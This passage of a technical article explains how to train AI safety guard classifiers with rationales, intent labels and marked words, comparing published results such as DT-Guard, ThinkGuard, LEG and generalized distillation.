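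A developer can start by having the teacher label each case and write a rationale without seeing the existing label. If the two labels match, the developer keeps the rationale. Otherwise, a person decides on the label, and the teacher writes a new rationale given that decision and ideally the person's reason for it. Cases that nobody has time to review can stay in the training set without a rationale.

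### Intent labels as intermediate targets

In DT-Guard, the intent label is an intermediate target, because the model outputs it before the risk category and the safety label, and each label can depend on the ones before it. For an input x,

p(intent, category, safety | x) = p(intent | x) p(category | x, intent) p(safety | x, intent, category).

This equation holds for any three labels in any order. The order matters when the model is used because it normally outputs the most likely intent and then computes the other labels as if that intent were certain. In training, the correct intent always comes before the category, so the model is not trained to recover from a wrong one.

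This example simplifies the shopkeeper's question to two intents and two categories, and its numbers are invented. The model assigns a probability of 0.45 to Normal and 0.55 to Risky.

| Intent | Category | Probability of this pair | Probability of Safe, given the pair | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275 | 0.99 | 0.423 |
| Normal | Illegal activities | 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 | 0.40 | 0.009 |
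| Risky | None | 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.1100 | 0.70 | 0.077 |
| Risky | Illegal activities | 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.4400 | 0.05 | 0.022 |

The products add up to 0.531, so over all four pairs the model slightly favors Safe, which is correct. But when it outputs one label at a time, it chooses Risky, then Illegal activities, then Unsafe with a probability of 0.95. It gets the intent wrong by a narrow margin, which then makes it confident in the wrong safety label. An operator who flags everything above 0.9 would block the shopkeeper. With only three intents, the operator could run the model once for each and add up the results, though this would be slower.

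Ferrao and colleagues found errors of this kind in a model that writes a one-sentence intent before its label. One prompt asks a "chemistry professor" to describe how to make a fictional relative of the poison ricin. The model wrote that the intent was to make a hypothetical substance and labeled the prompt safe. A version with further training wrote that the substance resembled a highly toxic one and labeled the prompt harmful. On WildGuard's test set, 69% of the first model's errors were harmful prompts that it labeled safe, often after repeating the cover story as the intent.

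A model can describe a prompt's intent correctly and still give the prompt the wrong label. In one comparison, two models described the intent of "Impersonate a data scientist" in the same words, but one labeled the prompt harmful and the other labeled it safe.

How much an intent label can add depends on its definition. DT-Guard's intent label mostly repeats its safety label, because Normal implies safe, while Risky and Attack both imply unsafe. If this holds for every Safe and Unsafe example, the intent label adds information only by separating Risky from Attack and by dividing the Borderline examples. Based on the published counts, it adds about 0.14 bits per example to the safety label's 1.23 bits. For responses it adds almost nothing, because Attack applies only to prompts.

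The intents in *Paved with True Intents* are sentences, such as "Get ways to insult someone." The guidelines required annotators to describe the user's goal and leave out any jailbreak technique. These sentences can distinguish two harmful prompts with different aims, while DT-Guard's intent label can't unless one of the prompts uses an attack. But they are longer than labels and harder to check automatically.

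### How much intent labels help

Intent labels alone raised DT-Guard's average F1 by 0.005. Nearly all of this gain was on prompts, as the overlap between intent and safety labels would suggest. F1 rose from 0.855 to 0.863 on prompts and from 0.847 to 0.848 on responses.

The evidence from DT-Guard is slight. More than half of the gain on prompts came from HarmBench, one of ten benchmarks, where F1 rose from 0.947 to 0.995. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so it measures recall but not false alarms. F1 on the other nine benchmarks rose by 0.004 on average. On WildGuard's prompts, many of them adversarial, F1 stayed at 0.870, although intent labels ought to help most with disguised requests.

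Ferrao and colleagues tested intents more thoroughly, on a much smaller dataset of difficult prompts. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix's English training data and ran them on the rest. They then chose prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. WildGuardMix labels 70.1% of these prompts as adversarial.

The six students wrote an intent for each prompt and rated its harm on a four-point scale, without seeing the original label. The researchers later reduced the scale to safe or harmful. The dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. The median annotation took 57 seconds, so labeling took roughly 30 hours in total. On prompts with more than one annotator, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 for the safe-or-harmful label. That is only moderate agreement, but the researchers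 had picked these prompts because they were hard to classify.

The most direct comparison with labels alone used Llama-3.1-8B. The model reached an F1 of 0.668 on two validation sets when trained to output just the label, and 0.750 when trained to output the intent and then the label. Part of this gap existed before training, since asking the untrained model for an intent as well raised its F1 from 0.631 to 0.670. Training then added 3.7 points to the label-only version and 8.0 points to the version with intents. The effect is larger than DT-Guard's, which fits the idea that reasons help most when there are few examples. However, the researchers also used these validation sets to choose the learning rates, and did not report the label-only version's scores on the final benchmarks.

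They went on to try three other ways of training with intents:

- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. The preferred output was the human annotation. The rejected ones were intents from the model itself that led to the wrong label or, in a second version, led to the right label but misdescribed the user's goal.
- **Distillation** trained students on rationales from a teacher that had seen the label and, in one condition, the human intent.
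- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest. One version rewarded correct labels in the right format. The other also rewarded intents that matched the human ones, with another model as judge.

The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training | Model | Written before the label | Average F1 |
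|---|---|---|---|
| None, best prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Depends on the prompt | 0.749 |
| SFT on intents and labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Intent | 0.792 |
| DPO against intents with wrong labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Intent | 0.812 |
| DPO against inaccurate intents | Llama-3.1-8B | Intent | 0.809 |
| GRPO, label reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning and intent | 0.818 |
| GRPO, label and intent reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning and intent | 0.836 |
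| SFT on intents and labels | Gemma-3-12B | Intent | 0.808 |
| Distillation with human intents | Gemma-3-12B | Reasoning and intent | 0.822 |

The SFT result is impressive for so little data, since WildGuard scores 0.804 on the same benchmarks after training on about 87,000 examples. Each DPO result is the best of ten runs, chosen on validation data. The averages over all ten runs were 0.795 and 0.786, against 0.792 for SFT, so DPO brought no clear improvement.

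The distillation results are also less convincing than the paper's summary suggests. Ferrao and colleagues compared three conditions for each of 12 teacher-student pairs: no intent, an intent from the teacher, and a human intent. A condition with intents performed best in 9 of the 12 pairs. Since two of the three conditions included intents, chance would give 8 on average.

In a separate test that kept the teacher, student and prompts the same, replacing WildGuardMix's original labels with new human labels raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding human intents raised it to 0.822. Correcting the labels helped as much as adding the intents, so a developer who pays people to write intents for difficult prompts should also have them reconsider the safety labels.

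The GRPO experiment gives the best evidence that accurate intents matter. The versions with and without the intent reward started from the same model and used the same answer format, and the reward raised F1 by 1.8 points. The published confidence intervals come from resampling, so they don't capture how much the score would vary between training runs. The GRPO model writes about 194 tokens per prompt, compared with 18 for the SFT model.

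Every model in the study that was trained on intents also outputs an intent at inference, as does DT-Guard. The two papers therefore support using intent as a short step before the safety label. They do not test whether training on intents would help a classifier that outputs only the safety label.

### Marked words and phrases

An annotator can mark the words in the prompt that justify the label instead of writing a reason. The marked words are quick to review, and a program can check that they appear in the prompt, which rules out invented evidence.

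In *REMEDy*, Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 6,011 prompts with phrases marked by category. Fourteen of the 21 categories cover harmful content, six cover the target of an action, and one covers phrases that sound harmful but aren't, such as "kill the lights." Marks can overlap. In "Explain how to steal from a church," the phrase "steal from a church" is marked as a criminal act, and "church" within it is marked as a target. People marked the first 1,000 prompts by hand. A language model then drafted marks for the rest, software removed marks that did not match the text or the list of categories, and people reviewed every prompt. About 12% of the prompts are paraphrases that another model wrote to fill out rare categories.

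Piano and colleagues tested what the marks contribute by training three models, one with labels only, one with all marks except the harmless ones, and one with all marks. The effect was largest on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table gives the share of these prompts that each model correctly passed.

| Base model | Labels only | Marks without the harmless ones | All marks |
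|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

For Llama, the false-positive rate on these prompts fell from 32% to 17%. Elsewhere the marks made little difference, and on WildGuard's test set all three models lost about two points of F1. The marks may not account for the whole drop in false positives, because the label-only models learned two labels, benign and malicious, while the full version had a third, "doubtful", for harmless prompts that look suspicious. Training on the three labels without any marks would show how much the extra label contributed.

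REMEDy's format puts the label before the marks. If the models keep to this order, the marks they write can't affect the label, and any benefit from the marks must come from training on them. An operator could then stop the output after the label and keep the speed of a plain classifier.

LEG is a guard model with separate output layers for predicting the safety label and for marking the words that explain it. The label doesn't depend on the predicted marks, so an operator can ignore them. Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG with a classifier of the same size trained only on labels, training on each of three datasets and testing on all three. With 304 million parameters, LEG scored higher in all nine combinations, by 2.4 points of F1 on average. With 86 million, it scored higher in five of nine, by 0.9 points on average. LEG's loss also gives extra weight to prompts that are difficult for the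 model, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that training on reasons can improve a classifier that outputs only labels, and the reasons were lists of words instead of written arguments.

People who agree on a label may still mark different words as their rationale, as *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows for hate speech. Keeping only the words that most annotators marked discards this variation. In that study, softer versions of the rationales, which preserve the disagreement, did better on the measures used.

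Marks also can't easily capture reasons that lie outside the suspicious phrase. Under REMEDy's rules, an annotator would mark "get the security tags off clothes" in the shopkeeper's question as harmless. The evidence that it is harmless is in the previous sentence, "My shop keeps losing stock," but REMEDy has no category for words that make another phrase innocent. A short written description of the user's intent would be more informative for a prompt like this.

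## Where to put the rationale in the training data

Once a rationale has passed its checks, the developer has to decide where to put it in the training target. In GuardReasoner's data, the rationale comes before the label, just as reasons normally come before a conclusion. If a classifier will output only labels, this order teaches it to predict the label from text that will be missing in use, and the long rationale takes up nearly all of the training signal.

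### When the reasoning disappears

Training on a rationale followed by a label fits p(r | x) and p(y | x, r), while label-only inference needs p(y | x). In principle, the first two determine the third:

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) p(y | x, r),

where the sum runs over every rationale the model might write. But estimating this sum means writing many rationales and averaging the label probabilities that follow them. Nothing in training makes the model's immediate answer agree with that average.

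To get an immediate answer, an operator has to start the output at the label field and let the model fill it in. In training, the label for the shopkeeper's question always came after a sentence noting that the user isn't asking for help stealing. Now the model has to predict the label without that sentence, which it was never trained to do.

Liu and colleagues call this a format mismatch and use it to explain why DT-Guard's average F1 fell by 2.8 points when every training target included a rationale. Scores dropped on all seven response benchmarks and eight of the ten prompt benchmarks.

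F1 fell most on HarmBench's prompts, from 0.995 to 0.805. These prompts are all harmful, so precision is 1 and recall is F1 / (2 − F1). Recall therefore fell from 99% to 67%, meaning the model missed about a third of the harmful prompts. It still caught everything in SimpleSafetyTests, a set of blunt harmful requests.

### Three label tokens among 283

A long rationale is a problem even when the model writes it out at inference, because the label gets little weight in the training loss. Suppose a target has 280 tokens of rationale and 3 tokens of label. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning averages the loss over all 283 tokens, so the label gets 3/283 of the weight, or about 1%.

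If the model goes from a 50/50 guess between "harmful" and "unharmful" to certainty about the correct label, the summed loss falls by ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls by the same amount if the loss on each rationale token drops by 0.0025. The model can therefore reduce the loss as much by matching the teacher's phrasing very slightly better as by learning the correct label.

Islam and colleagues designed ARBITER's loss to correct this. They divide the target into components and average the loss within each component before adding the results:

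L = λ_r L_r + λ_w L_w + λ_y L_y + λ_e L_e + λ_s L_s + λ_a L_a.

The first five terms cover the reasoning, the choice between the "safe" and "unsafe" arguments, the final label, the words cited as evidence, and fixed formatting such as brackets. The last term moves the comparison of the two arguments toward the correct side. Islam and colleagues set the weights λ by hand and report that the exact values matter little compared with the separate averaging.

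When there are only a rationale and a label, weighted equally, the label's share of the total weight rises from 1% to 50%. Each label token then has 1/6 of the total weight instead of 1/283, about 47 times as much.

Islam and colleagues trained each version on three datasets in turn and tested it on all three. Averaged over the nine combinations, F1 for harmful prompts comes out as follows:

| Reasoning before the label | Ordinary loss | Component-weighted loss |
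|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | – |
| A single line of reasoning | 69.7 | 78.9 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73.4 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary loss, models trained with a single line of reasoning did worse than models trained with none in all nine combinations. The worst case was the model trained and tested on ToxicChat, where F1 fell from 81.3 to 52.6. The component-weighted loss raised it to 83.3. The drop may have been largest on ToxicChat because fewer than 7% of its prompts are harmful, so the model trains on few "unsafe" labels.

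The extra weight on the label helps a great deal, but mostly by undoing damage from the long rationales. It doesn't remove the format mismatch, because ARBITER generates its reasoning before every label, so the weight applies to p(y | x, r). A label-only classifier needs that weight on p(y | x), which requires a different training target.

### Four other targets

The table shows how four designs would present the shopkeeper's question. The wording is illustrative, and r stands for the rationale "The user reports thefts from their own shop and asks for no help in stealing."

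| Design | Training target | Output in use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | "Safe" when the input asks for a label, and r when it asks for a rationale | "Safe" |
| Label first | "Safe", then r | "Safe", then stop |
| Mixed formats | "Safe" for some examples, and r followed by "Safe" for others | "Safe" |
| Separate output for words | "Safe" from one output layer, and a mark for each word of the prompt from another | "Safe" |

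All four train p(y | x) directly on at least some examples. They differ in how the rationale affects the rest of the model and how much it reduces the weight on the label.

### Separate tasks for labels and rationales

The idea of separate tasks became well known through Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, a study of general language tasks. They put a short prefix in front of each input to tell the model whether to produce the label or the rationale. The model trains on both versions of every example, with the loss

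L = L_label + λ L_rationale.

Here L_label comes from −log p(y | x) and L_rationale from −log p(r | x). The label prediction never depends on a rationale, and in use the operator asks only for the label. The two tasks share all of the model's parameters, so learning to explain an input can change how the model represents it when predicting the label. If the software averages each loss over its own tokens, a long rationale doesn't dilute the label loss. Each example needs a second training pass.

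Hsieh and colleagues trained T5-base (220 million parameters) on rationales from Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters). They tested accuracy on four datasets. Two are about whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI and ANLI), one contains common-sense questions, and one contains arithmetic problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
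| Rationale, then label | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Separate tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Training on separate tasks worked best on all four datasets. The model in the middle row, which writes its rationale at inference, did no better than the label-only model on two of them. Na's T5-base also did worse on safety when it reasoned before answering. A model this small seems to gain more from a rationale that it doesn't have to write at inference.

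The gains from separate tasks vary widely. Accuracy on ANLI improved by six points, but the label-only model was only about ten points above chance there. On e-SNLI, where the label-only model already scored 88%, the gain was about one point. A well-trained guard is closer to the e-SNLI case. The gain also depends on the teacher. On arithmetic, it shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4 when the rationales came from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model.

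### The label before the rationale

A simpler solution is to keep one target and reverse its order. The loss for an example becomes

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y).

Label-only inference requires only the first term. The rationale comes after the label, so it can't affect the label directly, but it can still affect training. The model draws on its internal representation of the input to write the rationale, so learning to write it adjusts that representation. For example, to explain why the shopkeeper's question is harmless, the model has to keep track of whose shop is losing stock, and it can then also use this information to predict the label.

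Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *THINKGUARD*, trained a safety classifier to give its label before its explanation. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 15,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses labeled by people. Larger models that had seen the correct labels wrote the explanations. Each example is a two-round conversation in which the model gives the safety label and any violated categories in the first round and the explanation in the second. An operator who doesn't need the explanation can stop after the first round.

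The published loss adds a label term to an explanation term that is summed over tokens. A long explanation therefore outweighs the label here too, unless the training software averages the loss for each round separately.

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on labels alone. Comparing this model with the one trained on rationales comes close to isolating the effect of the rationales, because both start from the same base model and predict the label without a rationale before it. The table gives F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds.

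| Benchmark | F1, labels only | F1, ThinkGuard | AUPRC, labels only | AUPRC, ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 75.6 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| Average | 72.3 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 79.1 |

(The paper prints 74.8 for ThinkGuard's average F1, but the four scores average 75.0.) Explanations made no clear difference on BeaverTails, the dataset both models trained on. The gain comes from ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, where AUPRC also rose, so the explanations probably did more there than shift the threshold. Wen and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of the 2.7-point average gain would recur in a second run.

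They also compared the two orders directly on BeaverTails. With 15,000 examples, the label-first model had an accuracy of 81.2% and an F1 of 82.3, compared with 78.1% and 81.7 for the explanation-first model. With 9,000 examples, the label-first model had higher accuracy (69.9% to 67.2%) but lower F1 (69.9 to 71.0), so the paper's claim that label-first training is consistently better is a little too strong. Both models also gained more than ten points of F1 from just 6,000 extra examples, which suggests that scores in this setup may vary a good deal from run to run. Still, the label-first model did about as well or better, and it can answer without writing an explanation.

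### Does the reasoning itself matter?

If a rationale helps even when it comes after the label, it may not work as reasoning. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this by damaging the rationales. They trained three small language models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on three multiple-choice datasets on common sense and elementary science. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a larger model, wrote the rationales. The scores below are averages over the nine model-dataset pairs.

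| Addition to the label | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Rationale with its words shuffled | 32.7% | 72.0% |
| 15 key tokens from the rationale | – | 74.2% |
| The same key tokens, shuffled | – | 73.8% |
| 15 words similar in meaning to the label | – | 64.8% |

Training on labels alone gave 64.9%. Putting the full rationale after the label worked better than putting it before in all nine pairs. When placed after the label, a scrambled rationale helped nearly as much as an intact one, and a short list of key tokens helped slightly more. Randomly masking the rationale also did little harm until more than about 60% of it was gone.

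An attribution method identified the key tokens by estimating how strongly each token of a rationale affected the answer of a model trained to reason before answering. In one example, the question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, and the key tokens include "strength" and "throw". Words that merely resembled the answer gave no benefit, so the useful words seem to be those that link the question to its answer.

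Human annotators chose less helpful words than the automatic method did. On QuaRel, their words raised the average from 69.8% to 73.4%, while the automatically chosen tokens raised it to 77.7%.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether extra computation could explain the gains from putting a rationale before the label, by replacing the rationale with a fixed number of meaningless tokens. GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 of these tokens, but it never matched the version trained on real rationales.

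Each QuaRel question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%, but Gemma-2B scored 20.5% there when shuffled rationales came first. Many of its outputs probably contained no valid answer, so the collapse to 32.7% probably wasn't caused by poor reasoning alone. The label-only baselines look weak. On one dataset, GPT-2 beat the newer Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, and all versions shared one learning rate and mostly default settings. As with GuardReasoner's baseline, better tuning might shrink the gap.

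Other work gives some support to putting the rationale last. Wadhwa and colleagues cite work from the same period by Chen and colleagues that reached the same conclusion, and the later ThinkGuard test somewhat favors this order for safety. The shuffling result is harder to apply to safety. A common-sense question often depends on a single link, such as the one between strength and throwing, while the shopkeeper's question depends on who is asking and why, which a bag of words may not capture.

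A developer can easily test this by training a second label-first guard on rationales with their words shuffled. If it scores as well as the first, the developer can replace written arguments with word lists, which are much easier to check.

### A separate output for the explanatory words

LEG takes this idea further by using marked words as the rationale instead of generated text. Islam and Surdeanu built it on DeBERTa, an encoder that produces a vector for each token. One layer combines these vectors to predict the safety label, while another processes each vector separately to mark words. In the shopkeeper's question, no word should be marked unsafe, not even "thieves".

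The training loss combines the two tasks:

L = L_label / (2σ₁²) + L_words / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂.

The model learns σ₁ and σ₂ along with its other parameters. For a given L_label, the total is lowest when σ₁² = L_label, which makes the label's weighted loss ½. The same holds for σ₂ and L_words, so the two tasks contribute equally as long as σ₁ and σ₂ track the losses. L_words is also an average over tokens, so a long prompt doesn't outweigh the label.

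LEG gives extra weight to difficult examples, and the most to those whose words usually appear in prompts of the same class. This weighting might explain part of LEG's advantage over a label-only classifier. Islam and Surdeanu's tests without it help show how much. The table gives average F1 over nine combinations of training and test data.

| Training | 86 million parameters | 304 million parameters |
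|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Labels and marked words | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Labels, marked words and extra weighting | 74.2 | 76.9 |

The marked words account for the whole gain in the smaller model and about half of it in the larger one. This split is approximate because the middle row seems to come from single runs, while the others are means of three. The improvement of about one point is modest, but it requires almost no extra computation when the classifier runs. Both models being compared choose their labels without a written rationale.

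When Islam and Surdeanu trained and tested the smaller model on ToxicChat, F1 fell from 76.6 with labels alone to 68.7 with LEG, a clear loss that the averages don't show. In one run, LEG caught 89.5% of the harmful prompts, but only 54% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Choosing a better threshold on separate data raised that run's F1 from 67.4 to 75. Training on explanatory words can therefore change how readily a classifier flags text, and comparing classifiers at one fixed threshold may make this look like a change in accuracy.

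### Mixing examples with and without rationales

In the mixed training that Sreedhar and colleagues tried at NVIDIA, a marker in the input tells the model whether to write a rationale before the label. For an example with the marker set to "off", the loss is

L = −log p(y | x, off),

and for the others it is

L = −log p(r | x, on) − log p(y | x, r, on).

With reasoning switched off, Llama-3.1-8B did better when trained on a mix of rationales and label-only targets than when trained on label-only targets alone. The rationales more than made up for the mixed version having seen only half as many label-only targets.

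Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google:

| Training and use | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | 0.832 | 0.807 |
| Mixed training, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.816 |
| Mixed training, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.830 |

Llama's label-only mode kept the full benefit of training on rationales, while Gemma's kept less than half, so a smaller model may depend more on writing out its reasoning. On custom policies, Gemma's label-only mode scored 0.831 whether or not it was trained on rationales.

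Most of the improvement comes from a few benchmarks. On Llama, two of the nine account for almost 90% of it. F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.796 on OpenAI's moderation set, and from 0.879 to 0.925 on the responses in XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless requests that sound dangerous. Gemma also improved on OpenAI's set, from 0.657 to 0.710. On prompts from WildGuard's own test set, both mixed models did slightly worse than the label-only ones.

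ThinkGuard's results show a similar pattern, with no gain in F1 on the dataset it was trained on. If this pattern is real, rationales help little on inputs that resemble the training data and more on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tests only on held-out training data could then miss most of the benefit.

Shorter rationales would dilute the label less in a mixed training set. Sreedhar and colleagues found that one-sentence rationales of about 15 tokens gave the same average F1 on safety benchmarks as full rationales of about 300 tokens when the model wrote them out at inference. For a three-token label, this shortening raises the label's share of a target that includes a rationale from 1% to 17%. They don't report results for a model trained on a mixed set with one-sentence rationales, which would be a natural next experiment.

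NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a released guard of this kind, based on Gemma-3-4B. A short command at the end of the prompt turns reasoning on or off. The guide recommends the fast mode for standard policies and the reasoning mode for complex or unfamiliar ones. Its sample code for reading custom labels treats any answer it can't interpret as safe. An operator who copies this code and turns reasoning on should change that default, because the code would mark a text as safe whenever the rationale reached the length limit before the label.

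### DT-Guard's mixtures

An even mixture had the opposite effect on DT-Guard. Liu and colleagues compared four formats, all with intent labels and all tested without written reasoning:

| Rationales in the training targets | Prompts | Responses | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| All examples | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| A random half | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| All Borderline examples and half of the others | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

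Adding rationales to a random half of the examples lowered the average by 1.6 points, whereas Sreedhar and colleagues saw a gain of 1.5. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. DT-Guard's corpus has 811,897 examples, WildGuard's training set about 87,000 and ThinkGuard's 15,000, and the effect of adding rationales goes from negative to positive as the datasets get smaller. This fits the idea that rationales matter most when labels are scarce. But the three projects also used different base models, teachers and target formats, and DT-Guard's intent labels may already supply some of what a rationale would add.

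The way the software averages the loss could matter just as much. In an even mixture of the 283-token targets from earlier and targets that contain only the 3 label tokens, each pair of examples has 286 tokens, of which 6 are label tokens. If every token in a batch counts equally, the labels get 2% of the weight in the loss. If the software first averages within each example, they get just over 50%, because the label-only examples count as much as the long ones. The same training file can therefore give the labels 24 times as much weight under the second setting. DT-Guard's published loss is a sum over tokens, which suggests the lower figure, though the training software may have rescaled it. A developer should check this setting before concluding that a mixture doesn't work.

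DT-Guard's best format includes a rationale with every Borderline example, on the theory that ambiguous cases need explaining most. Its small lead over training without rationales comes entirely from classifying responses, and it scores slightly lower on prompts (0.859 against 0.863).

The small overall change on prompts combines large gains and losses on individual benchmarks. Compared with the version without rationales, F1 rose by about six points on XSTest and on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless. It fell by almost ten points on Sorry-Bench, a set of requests that a chatbot should refuse, and by about six or seven on two other benchmarks. If the model had simply become less likely to flag prompts, that could explain much of this pattern, although its recall on HarmBench stayed above 99%. Scores at several thresholds would show whether the rationales made the model better at distinguishing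 harmful prompts from harmless ones or only moved its cutoff.

This format's two-point lead over the random half is also surprising, because the two training sets are almost the same. If both used the whole corpus, they differ only in about 22,400 Borderline examples (2.8% of the data), which have a rationale in one set but not the other.

Those examples may also matter because of the "Borderline" label. In the random half, about 22,400 targets give that label with no rationale before it. The best format has no such targets, so the model never learns to output "Borderline" in a label-only answer. When it runs without reasoning, it probably chooses "Safe" or "Unsafe" almost every time. Liu and colleagues don't say how they scored "Borderline" outputs on benchmarks with only two labels, but any fixed rule would make some of them wrong.

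The improvement might therefore come from removing an awkward third label, with the rationales contributing little. To test this, a developer could train another version with no rationales and no Borderline examples. If it also scored about 0.860, the explanations for ambiguous cases would have added nothing.

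## Using a teacher that reads the rationale and a student that does not

In most of the designs above, the student learns to write rationales or to mark words. A developer can instead give the rationale to a separate teacher model and train the student on the teacher's scores. The student then maps prompts to labels in both training and use, so there is no format mismatch and no long text to outweigh the label. But the rationale can influence the student only through one number per example, the teacher's estimate of how likely the prompt is to be harmful.

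### Learning with privileged information

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist set out the theory behind this setup in 2009. Each training example has an input x, a label y and additional information x* that the classifier won't have once it is deployed. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a biopsy, where x is the image, x* is an oncologist's report on it and y is whether the tissue is cancerous. For a guard model, x is the prompt and x* is the rationale.

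The hope is that x* reduces the number of examples needed. Statistical learning theory bounds a classifier's error R on new data by its error R_n on n training examples plus a term that shrinks as n grows. With probability 1 − δ,

R ≤ R_n + O(((C − log δ) / n)^α),

where C measures how flexible the classifier is. If some classifier of the chosen kind gets every training example right, α is 1. In the hardest cases, where none does, α is ½. The difference is large. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples at the fast rate are worth 1,000,000 at the slow one.

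Vapnik and Vashist looked for a way to reach the fast rate on hard problems. They worked with support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible and assign each training example a slack, the amount by which it falls short of its side of the margin. Once the slacks are known, the corrected problem is separable and the fast rate applies. No human teacher could write down the slacks, but an explanation of the example, x*, might make them easy to estimate. Vapnik and Vashist's method, SVM+, therefore learns both the boundary and a correcting function from x* to the slack. SVM+ helps when the correcting function is much simpler than the boundary.

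A useful rationale for a guard model therefore shows how difficult the example is, rather than restating the label, which the training set already contains.

### Three steps and one loss

Lopez-Paz and colleagues extended the idea to any kind of classifier by combining it with distillation. Their method, generalized distillation, has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict the labels from x*.
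2. Convert the teacher's score f for each example into a soft label, s = σ(f / T).
3. Train the student on x, using both the original (hard) labels and the soft ones.

With two classes, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any score into a probability. The temperature T pulls the soft labels toward 0.5 as it rises. If p is the student's probability that the example is harmful, the loss is

L = (1 − λ) ℓ(y, p) + λ ℓ(s, p),

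where ℓ(t, p) = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p) is the usual cross-entropy and λ sets how much the student imitates the teacher. In the original method the teacher reads only x*. A guard's teacher would normally read the prompt as well.

Since ℓ is linear in its target, training with this loss is the same as training on the single target (1 − λ)y + λs. The table shows worked examples for two prompts that annotators labeled harmful, with invented teacher scores, T = 4 and λ = 0.5.

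| Prompt | Hard label | Teacher's score | Soft label | Student's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I get the tag off a jacket so I can leave without paying?" | 1 | 4 | 0.731 | 0.866 |
| "My novel has a shoplifter in it. List the tools and steps for removing tags." | 1 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.762 |

Suppose the student gives both prompts a probability of 0.80. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score is this probability minus the target. With hard labels, the gradient is −0.20 for both prompts, so training raises both scores equally. With the combined targets, it is −0.066 for the open thief's prompt and +0.038 for the novelist's, so training raises the first score and lowers the second.

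The student learns that the novelist's request is harmful but close to the boundary. This puts less pressure on it to learn a crude rule, such as treating every mention of a shoplifter as harmful, in order to classify this one prompt with high confidence. The lower target also limits the damage if the annotators got the label wrong.

With equal weights, a harmful example's target stays above 0.5, so the teacher can soften a label but never reverse it. The student's scores also fall in a narrower range. A student that matched these targets perfectly would flag neither prompt at a threshold of 0.9, so the operator has to choose a new threshold after this kind of training.

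A high temperature is useful only when the teacher is very confident. At T = 1, scores of 4 and 8 become nearly equal probabilities, 0.982 and 0.9997, but at T = 4 they become 0.731 and 0.881. For the scores in the table, T = 1 would have kept the two prompts further apart, at 0.982 and 0.599.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues also give conditions under which the student should gain. Learning from hard labels alone, its error is bounded by about C_s / √n + ε_s, where C_s is the student's flexibility and ε_s is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Learning through the teacher, the bound is about

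(C_s + C_t) / n^α + ε_t + ε_l,

where C_t and ε_t are the teacher's flexibility and remaining error, and ε_l is the error the student makes in imitating it. The second bound is lower if the teacher is simple and accurate, the student can imitate it, and α is greater than ½. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that α should be greater because a soft label carries more information than a hard one, but they don't prove it. The advantage is largest when n is small.

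### When the rationale gives away the label

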